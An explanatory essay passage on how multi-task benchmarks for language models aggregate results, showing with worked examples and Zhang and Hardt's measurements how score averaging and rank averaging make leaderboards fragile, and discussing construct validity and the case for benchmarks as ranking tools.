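Because any one test is narrow, developers usually combine several, which is sensible up to a point. Liao and colleagues sampled 103 machine-learning papers and found that more than 65% had used three datasets or fewer. But whoever combines the tasks also decides what the total score represents, and the benchmark's name may not reflect that. If a benchmark has eight mathematics tasks and two law tasks, mathematics makes up 80% of a plain average.

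Averaging scores also gives more influence to tasks on which scores vary widely. Suppose models A and B take two yes-or-no tests. A scores 80% and 60%, and B scores 70% and 68%, so A has the higher average, 70% to 69%. If half the labels in the first test were random, A's score there would fall to 65% and B's to 60%. A would still be better on the first test and B on the second, but B would now have the higher average, 64% to 62.5%.

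Averaging ranks instead of scores avoids that problem, but it lets the addition of a third model reverse the order of two others. Suppose A beats B on three tasks and B beats A on two, so A has the better average rank, 1.4 to 1.6. The organiser then adds a weak model, C, which comes last on the first three tasks but second on the other two. A falls to third on those two tasks, which worsens its average rank to 1.8 and puts it behind B, whose average hasn't changed.

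| Model | Rank on tasks 1–3, with C | Rank on tasks 4–5, with C | Average rank without C | Average rank with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | – | 2.6 |

Adding C to the ranking moves B ahead of A, even though A and B have not changed, C wins no tasks, and A still beats B on three of the five. HELM, a collection of language-model tests, has ranked models by how often they beat a rival on a task, which is equivalent to ranking them by average rank.

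Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, connect this to a famous result about elections, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns rules that turn several rankings into one. With three or more models, no such rule can accept every possible set of rankings and also guarantee all of the following:

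- A model that is ahead of another on every task is ahead of it overall.
- No single task decides the whole ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task, so a third model cannot change it.

Zhang and Hardt measured how often real rankings are fragile, which the theorem does not show. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they used a program to search for the amounts of random labelling on each task that would change the overall ranking most. For eleven that use ranks, the program searched for weaker models whose addition would most change the order of the top fifth.

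The more the tasks in a benchmark differed in how they ranked the models, the more easily the combined ranking changed. Among the benchmarks that average scores, the correlation between the two was 0.96. On SuperGLUE, whose language tasks mostly rank models similarly, the worst disturbance reversed the order of 12% of model pairs. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixed mathematics, science and common sense, it reversed 54%, and one of the 100 models moved about 85 places. For over half of the benchmarks that use ranks, adding weak models could move a top model at least halfway through the leading group.

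These are worst cases, and the search could randomise nearly all of a task's labels, which amounts to dropping the task. When at least half of the labels had to stay unchanged, the share of reversed pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13%, though one model still moved about 45 places. The overall ranking is independent of the weights only if all the tasks rank the models identically, in which case the extra tasks add nothing to it. Allouah and Duchi showed that combining several criteria can also make a leaderboard easier to overfit. Someone choosing a model for a particular job can avoid much of this by ignoring the total and weighting the separate task scores to suit the job.

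### What a general ranking is for

Critics object that many leaderboards don't measure a defined ability. Dhar and colleagues classify this as a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to. The complaints in the papers they reviewed include vague concepts, tasks that cover too little of what their names suggest, and broad conclusions drawn from a few popular datasets. There is no agreed population of "language understanding" or "reasoning" cases to sample from, so a score of 80% on a reasoning test describes performance only on those particular questions. On this view, a leaderboard's designers should first define the ability they mean to measure and then show that the scores reflect that ability, for example by showing that they predict success at real work.

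Hardt concedes most of this. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he lists the usual complaints, including that models exploit accidental patterns in the data and that results fail to transfer to the real world, and writes, "All of this is true." He defends benchmarks for the more modest purpose of ranking models, and calls rankings their "primary scientific export", because the order of methods has often held on new data when the scores did not. Salaudeen and Hardt likewise argue that a good benchmark should mainly rank models reliably, and that this may not require clean labels. They caution against using their findings to support other uses, such as measuring what a model can do.

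For ImageNet, the two positions are compatible. Its scores were a poor guide to how well a network would recognise objects elsewhere, but its competition still led researchers to better networks. This defence is harder to extend to today's general leaderboards for language models. It depends on rankings staying the same when the test changes, and on those leaderboards the order can depend on which tasks and rival models the organiser includes. Even a reliable ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough for a particular hospital's patients, so the hospital needs a score on its own cases.
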